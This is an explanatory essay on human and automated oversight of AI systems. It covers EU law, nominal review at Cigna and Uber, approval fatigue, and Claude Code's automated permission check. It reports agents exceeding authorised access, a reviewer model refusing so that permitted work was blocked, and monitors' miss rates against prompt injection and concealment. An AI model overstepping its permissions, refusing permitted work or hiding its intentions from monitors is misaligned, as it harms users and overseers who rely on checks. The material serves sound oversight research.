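A bigger problem is that the most serious decisions sometimes have to be made the fastest. Human approval works for a loan because the applicant can wait a day. Some proponents of matching oversight to risk recommend that a person confirm safety-critical manoeuvres by self-driving cars, including collision avoidance, or hold strict authority over them. But a car that waited for confirmation could hit the obstacle before the person responded.

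Neither rating depends on how many decisions the system makes, so a loan system gets the same level of oversight in one branch as it would across a whole country. If each clerk can review 200 files a day, reviewing 10,000 refusals a day takes 50 clerks, and reviewing 100,000 takes 500. A bank that expanded that much without hiring more clerks would still have a human in the loop, but each clerk would have a tenth of the time for each file.

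The expected-harm formula shows how much oversight must improve as the stakes rise. If a harmful action becomes ten times as severe, the share that escapes the checks must fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep expected harm the same. A 90 percent catch rate would have to rise to 99 percent, or to 99.9 percent if the harm became a hundred times as severe. Moving a person from on the loop to in the loop does not guarantee such an improvement. If people cannot achieve it, even with help from automated checks, a consistent supporter of this view should restrict the system's access or not deploy it.

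### Microsoft's version

Some companies have adopted similar principles for their own AI. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes Microsoft's aim to build "humanist" AI that remains subordinate and controllable. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

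The code addresses causal power through the model's behavior. A stop button gives overseers no real option if the model can evade it, so they benefit from a model that accepts being stopped. But a written rule does not ensure that training will produce such a model.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to treat AI models as insider risks, much like powerful employees who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). One of his seven rules calls for an emergency brake, and he summed up his attitude as "Trust the model the least". Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* lists tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures among his other measures. He also warned deployers not to rely only on model makers'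 assurances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

The comparison with insiders is useful because companies already limit what any one employee can do, however much they trust that person. It fits widely used models less well, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, which employees rarely do. Being able to stop a model in an emergency also helps only if someone knows when to do it.

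### Does the law require a result or only an arrangement?

The wording of Article 14 falls between the two. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", and oversight must "aim to prevent or minimise" risks. Sterz and colleagues interpret this as a minimum threshold: the measures must be capable of reducing risk, so a stop button that did nothing would not qualify. But the article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and most of its detailed provisions concern what overseers must be able to do rather than the results they achieve.

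Article 26 similarly requires deployers to appoint suitable people and support them, but lets deployers organise their own resources. Its duty to suspend a risky system is more demanding, but applies only once someone has reason to suspect a problem. An organisational chart can show who is responsible for oversight but not whether that person has ever changed a decision, yet IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often offer one as proof of oversight and assume it is enough.

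More detailed rules may help. The Commission is due to publish guidelines on both articles, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already issued its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. According to Sterz and colleagues, a company that follows an official technical standard will only be presumed to comply, so courts may still have to decide what "effective" means. Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance is hard to test because the criteria are difficult to turn into measurements.

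Regulators have good reason to set rules for oversight arrangements rather than results, because an inspector can check the arrangements before anyone is harmed and a good result may be due to luck. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after other precautions, so oversight does not have to catch everything.

Two banks could have equally well-trained clerks, identical override buttons and complete logs, yet one might catch 80 percent of wrong refusals and the other 5 percent. An inspector could measure this difference by slipping files with known errors into the clerks' work. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no past cases to copy, so the inspector would have to rely on how the oversight is set up or on drills that might not resemble the real event.

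## The objection that human oversight is often nominal

The objection is that human oversight can exist only on paper, because people often cannot detect a system's errors. A rule requiring human involvement still makes the system look safe enough to use, and when the system then does harm, the person who was supposed to be watching takes the blame. Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that regulators should assume oversight does not work until someone shows that it does.

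Of the 41 policies Green reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which an organisation can get around by having someone click a button. Another 14 stress that officials may overrule the system. The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely.

Green's criticism applies only to what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, not to a technical team that studies thousands of past decisions.

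### Why people miss errors

Someone with automation bias may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or may follow its advice despite evidence against it. Green cites research in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations from the system may not help. In some experiments he reviews, they led people to trust the advice more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

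Attention also fades when nothing goes wrong. A clerk who has just read 500 correct refunds has little reason to read the next one carefully. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where little happens. Staying attentive is harder with a more reliable system, because its errors are further apart.

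Bainbridge's best-known irony is that automation erodes the skills people need to take over when it fails. Operators who no longer do the routine work get out of practice, so they become less prepared to step in as the automation improves. The cases the machine cannot handle also tend to be the difficult ones.

Evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could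 explain part of the drop.

Reviewers are also usually short of time, and checking an answer properly can take as long as working it out. Green thinks checking is often the harder task. An agency typically buys software because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes.

People can also intervene too much. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they are harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

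Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors corrects 30. If she also wrongly reverses 5 percent of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 48 new errors. The total rises from 50 to about 68, even though she caught most of the system's mistakes. Her review could still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects do much more harm than the ones she adds, for example if she stops fraudulent payments and delays legitimate ones by a day.

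### What experiments have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

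The AI in those experiments is now several generations old, so we can learn little about current systems from the average. The pattern may be more durable. If it holds, reviewers will improve accuracy on fewer tasks as AI overtakes people at more of them. But the experiments measured typical performance, which is a poor guide to how likely someone would be to stop a single disastrous action.

Other researchers have planted errors to see whether people notice them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the others. All 44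 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically.

The sample was small, and advice that is wrong in half of all cases is unusual. A lower error rate would do less damage overall but would also give doctors less reason to be suspicious.

### How a nominal check makes a system acceptable

Policymakers often allow controversial systems on the condition that humans oversee them. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". If the review does not catch errors, policymakers have permitted the system without making it safer.

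Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It allowed judges to consider scores at sentencing from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias in such software and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

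Green considers this circular. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it must not change any. He thinks officials who would not trust a system without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

He also argues that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to systems that are unjust in themselves, such as accurate facial recognition used for mass surveillance. This is an objection to the system's purpose, and people who approve of that purpose would see good oversight as a reason to go ahead.

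His evidence that oversight rules give false comfort comes from what policymakers, courts and vendors have said in defence of these systems. Their statements show that they rely on oversight to justify the systems, but not how many agencies would have rejected a system without that justification.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PxDx to compare the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on an approved list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could deny it without opening the patient's file.

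According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

According to the reporters' sources, Cigna wanted the reviews to be fast because processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about as much, so it was often cheaper to pay the bill. Signing denials in batches removed most of the processing cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

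One denied claim was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records contained no earlier diagnosis of the deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments, which used code-matching software and not AI or an algorithm. In a fuller statement, Cigna said the process covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically paid 94 percent of the claims it checked. It said that nobody was denied care, because patients had already received the treatment. It also said that its doctors reviewed claims whose codes did not match, and that physicians could resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

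Most of this reply concerns how much harm the process did. If the 94 percent figure also held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials were among about 5 million claims. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little to the objection, because a person can rubber-stamp the output of any software.

A doctor cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the sign-off could hardly have caught a wrong denial. But the speed does not show how many denials were wrong, and appeals are a poor guide to that. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported that about 80 percent of appealed denials under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned, a figure cited by the chair of a congressional committee. Those were denials of requests for approval before treatment, however, and people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case.

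Patients sued, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. Cigna argued that its doctors were making the decisions, as its insurance plans promised, because they used the software. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), saying that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

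The judge was assuming at that stage that the patients' allegations were true. He also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. According to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the trial is due to begin in November 2027.

The ruling relied on wording that required a medical director to make the decision, and on a California law that allows only qualified health professionals to issue such denials. A rule that merely forbids "solely" automated decisions would have given the patients a weaker case.

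### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator who had little control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors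 froze.

American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but the ones on that plane had not yet been replaced. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand in an emergency, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

Elish acknowledges that automation has made air travel much safer overall. Her complaint is that pilots remained responsible after much of the control had passed to software.

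Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and investigators traced the fault to its software. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish expects blame to fall on operators more often when an accident gets immediate publicity.

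Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief called the investigation "sloppy", although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96 percent of the time.

### Uber's fatal test crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human on the loop was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whose job was to sit behind the wheel and take over if something went wrong.

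The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Fortune (2019) reported that the software first classified her as a vehicle, changed its classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. They had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The car alerted Vasquez about 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to respond.

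Vasquez had been looking away from the road for an extended period, towards where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause of the collision was that she failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone.

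The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation produces. Uber had video of its drivers at work but rarely checked it, and it had removed the second employee who used to ride in each test car. The board's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests.

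Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This case only partly fits Elish's account. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact, so Vasquez had more control than the word "nominal" suggests. Still, only she faced a criminal penalty, although Uber had given one person a monotonous job that research had long shown people do badly and had not checked whether she was doing it.

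### Agents and the loss of oversight skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make these problems worse. The person who oversees an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. At each permission prompt, that person must judge whether an action is safe while keeping track of the agent's plan, earlier actions and the tools it is using. After many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

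People who raise this objection cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or when the tests do not cover an error.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who writes less code gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it, and a beginner who has always relied on an agent may never acquire that knowledge. The programmer may then rely on the agent even more.

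The agent can also change in response to its overseers. Suppose a tired user approves a plan after skimming a confident summary, and the developer counts the approval as a success when training the next version. Training will then favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which lead to even quicker approvals. This can happen without the developer intending it whenever approval is used as a proxy for careful review.

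There is strong evidence, from many kinds of automation, that people approve too readily. The evidence that overseeing agents does people lasting damage is thinner, and includes studies of people writing essays with chatbots and programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues do not report how many harmful actions the same people caught before and after months of supervising agents. The training loop is a prediction about what developers' incentives could produce.

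One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Adapting to agents is likely to be harder, because a search engine returns documents for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions within a plan already under way. People may still get better at this with practice.

### Making institutions responsible

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which makes an agency's leaders responsible for showing that a system should be used at all. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

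An agency would first have to justify the system in writing. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need experimental evidence that people could oversee the system effectively. Researchers could begin with cheap tests on members of the public, then test the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff responded to the system, for example by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group.

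How much people should be involved would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement.

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

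Green thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision is routine. He differs in this from those who want more human control whenever the stakes rise.

His proposal suits a court or welfare office that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, which may book travel and edit a database on the same day. No experiment could cover every task in advance, so an agency would have to restrict the agent to tasks it had tested or accept evidence from similar tasks.

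### Changing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on the working conditions of the overseer. They want developers to build agents that keep people thinking and employers to organise the work so that people stay alert and skilled. Their proposals include:

- having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation
- reserving approval for consequential actions, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together
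- planting known errors, or "canaries", to find out whether reviewers catch them
- tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same
- enforcing breaks, rotating staff and having them regularly do the task without AI
- keeping oversight separate from anyone who benefits when the output is approved

Several of these would have exposed the problems at Cigna and Uber. If Cigna had put 200 plainly wrong denials into its doctors' batches and the doctors had signed them all, managers would have known the review was not working. Uber could have discovered that a driver was looking at a phone by watching video it already had.

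In both cases, however, the company had the information and did not act on it. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many claims they had cleared. Better tools for measuring oversight will not help an organisation that wants fast oversight, which is a reason to combine these changes with Green's demand that leaders answer for the result.

Proper review also takes a lot of time. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100, or more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know their managers are timing them may just wait before they click. Many of the proposals draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test the full set on people overseeing agents.

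### When a human check helps

Some human checks do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), cited by Green, found that the workers overrode many of the tool's mistakes. The workers could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. Similarly, the doctor who reversed van Terheyden's denial had a complete medical record and enough time to read it. People also tend to do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the system's advice.

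A check is more likely to help if the reviewer has information the system lacks or is better than the system at the task. Even a reviewer who misses most errors can be worthwhile if each error is very harmful and a false alarm causes only a short delay. For example, a person who stops 30 percent of harmful irreversible payments reduces the expected loss by 30 percent.

That saving disappears if the company relaxes because someone is checking. If it uses the reviewer's presence to justify doubling the number of payments of the same kind that the system makes, the expected loss is 40 percent higher than it was with no reviewer.

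## The view that automated checks protect better than human approval

Companies that sell coding agents have responded to users' careless approvals by having software do most of the approving. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before most actions that changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August 2026, which means a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

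Other companies have made similar changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that OpenAI released in April for its coding agent, Codex. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes another, which is now the default for new users of the programming tool Cursor.

Defenders of these checks claim that software stops more harm than a typical user does, because it checks the five-hundredth action of the day as closely as the first. They do not claim that it judges better than a careful expert.

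### How the check in Claude Code works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the design. The agent can read files, search code and edit files within the user's project without the check, because these actions can do little lasting damage and the user can review the edits afterwards. The check examines most other actions, including commands run on the computer and anything that reaches the internet.

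The check judges each action using the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the check's input so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them (prompt injection). A separate scan looks for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

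The check first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons at more length about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. The check has more than twenty default blocking rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

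In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the assignment because it didn't match the request.

When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that Claude Code never approves automatically, such as using a tool that the user has marked "ask".

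### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic concludes that many people approve by reflex. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all prompts turned off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for this from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so warning people about the danger may not be enough.

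*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and attributes 105 partly to user review. In 80 reports, the user had allowed every action in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive person might not have understood the command.

However, a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of prompts. OpenAI's automated check, which does not get tired, approves around 99 percent of the requests it reviews, a larger share than Claude Code's users approve.

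By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that their decisions depend on what they are asked to approve. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, while a typical prompt shows one line of code. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts that show a single-line command give users the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give them the most.

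But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent does not measure how often users catch dangerous plans. Asking people for more general decisions does not always help either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

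### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

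The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they stopped.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5 percent. Together, the testers and the check would have caught 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the check's, so perhaps some commands are hard for both people and software to recognize as harmful.

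Replacing the testers with the check cut the number of dangerous commands that got through from 910 to 116. By the expected-harm formula, people could then run almost eight times as many equally risky actions before total harm exceeded its earlier level. People will probably run more actions, because auto mode makes it easier to run several agents at once. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel.

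The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of their poor performance. Even their early rate was far below the check's, so more breaks would not have brought them close to it.

### How far the result applies to real users

Anthropic designed and published the study and sells the product. It also benefits when customers let agents work for longer, and it advertises that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. These interests are a reason for another group to repeat the experiment, though the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to attribute to presentation.

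A bigger problem is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no data to lose, and a developer whose mistake could take down an employer's website may read more carefully. But people who know they are in a study may also be more careful than usual, so the 13.6 percent could be too low or too high.

Real users also know things that a tester does not, such as which folder belongs to a colleague. The experiment used commands that anyone who understood them would recognize as dangerous, so this knowledge had little chance to matter. Anthropic does not state how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the check's 89 percent result depends heavily on which ones were chosen.

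### Real sessions and outside attacks

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

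Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages do not measure how often serious harm occurs in all sessions. If Anthropic flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, for example, there would be 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 in auto mode, which reverses the result. Anthropic does not report what share of each kind of session it flagged.

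Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic suggests manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if both modes protected people equally well. A model also did the grading, so it may have missed the same kinds of harm that the automated check missed.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the check. Across those attacks and others that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. The check also improved on the unseen attacks alone, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the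 miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the automated check turned off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

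The developer Simon Willison agrees that relying on constant human approval is unsafe. Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the automated check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage whether a person or an automated check approved the action.

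### False alarms and vague requests

For the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic reported only how the check handled dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. A check's usefulness also depends on how often it blocks legitimate work, because users who are blocked repeatedly may turn it off.

In March, Anthropic reported a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day faces about four false alarms, and after most of them it only has to try again. The quick judgement alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Adding the slower review cut false alarms to 0.4 percent, but in exchange Anthropic accepted a rise in misses to 17 percent. Only 52 real cases were available,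 so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates when requests are vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 vague tasks, such as a request to cancel old jobs on a shared computer that didn't make clear exactly which jobs the user meant. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later gave the same tasks to a newer version of Claude Code.

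| Test of Claude Code's check | Harmful or unauthorised actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: vague requests | 81% | 20% |
| Anthropic, August 2026: clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026: vague requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026: limits stated | 8% | 2% |

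The versions, tasks and definitions differ between rows, so the rows do not form a trend. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The November miss rates come from only 24 unauthorised actions. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted those 24 to the same check, the number it missed varied from 10 to 16.

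Vague requests caused most of the unauthorised actions. Across Claude Code and two other products, 132 of 143 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files but didn't tell it to leave other people's files alone. No automated check could reliably enforce a limit that nobody had given it, but the user might have recognised a colleague's name in an approval prompt.

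When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, Claude Code's check made far fewer errors of both kinds. The agents improved even more, and none of the three proposed an unauthorised action in 384 new attempts at the tasks. A sentence of clear instruction at the start can therefore prevent mistakes that neither a person nor a check would reliably catch later. However, the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and users may forget some of them in practice.

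### One check for every user

Different people make different mistakes, but Anthropic gives every user's automated check the same core instructions. A flaw in those instructions could cause a correlated failure, affecting all users at once, even though users can add their own rules and trusted services.

Yang and colleagues saw a small version of this when they replaced the check's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower review, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. The check wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23. If a company released such a change to all its users without noticing the problem, their agents would stall on the same day.

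A change that made the check too lenient could go unnoticed for longer than one that made it too strict, because excess blocks would be obvious. Suppose a faulty update leads 1,000 users' agents to propose the same destructive command, and the check allows it. In auto mode, all 1,000 agents run it. If users also had to approve the command, and caught it 5 percent of the time, as the testers did, about 50 would refuse. Approval would directly protect only those 50, but a report from any of them could alert the company.

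These tests also concern ordinary harms, such as deleted data and leaked passwords, so they provide little evidence about an AI system that deliberately hides its actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's check caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, but they warn that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

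### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic itself recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. In March it acknowledged that someone who already approves every action carefully might be less safe with the automated check. Similarly, the Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews another person's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

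This advice makes sense if the person has few decisions to make, enough time for each, and information the check lacks, even though people in an experiment missed 86 percent of dangerous commands. Users can keep the check too, by leaving auto mode on and marking particular tools as always requiring approval.

An automated check can also make human review more manageable by reducing the number of approval requests. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have required approval in manual mode. The check approves 713 and rejects 7. The agent finds a safer alternative for 4 of those, so the user considers only 3.

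Three prompts are easier to read carefully than 720, but showing fewer prompts may not be enough. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. A user deciding whether to change a live database would also need to see what the change would do, which records it would affect and whether anyone could restore them.

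## How risk and oversight are measured

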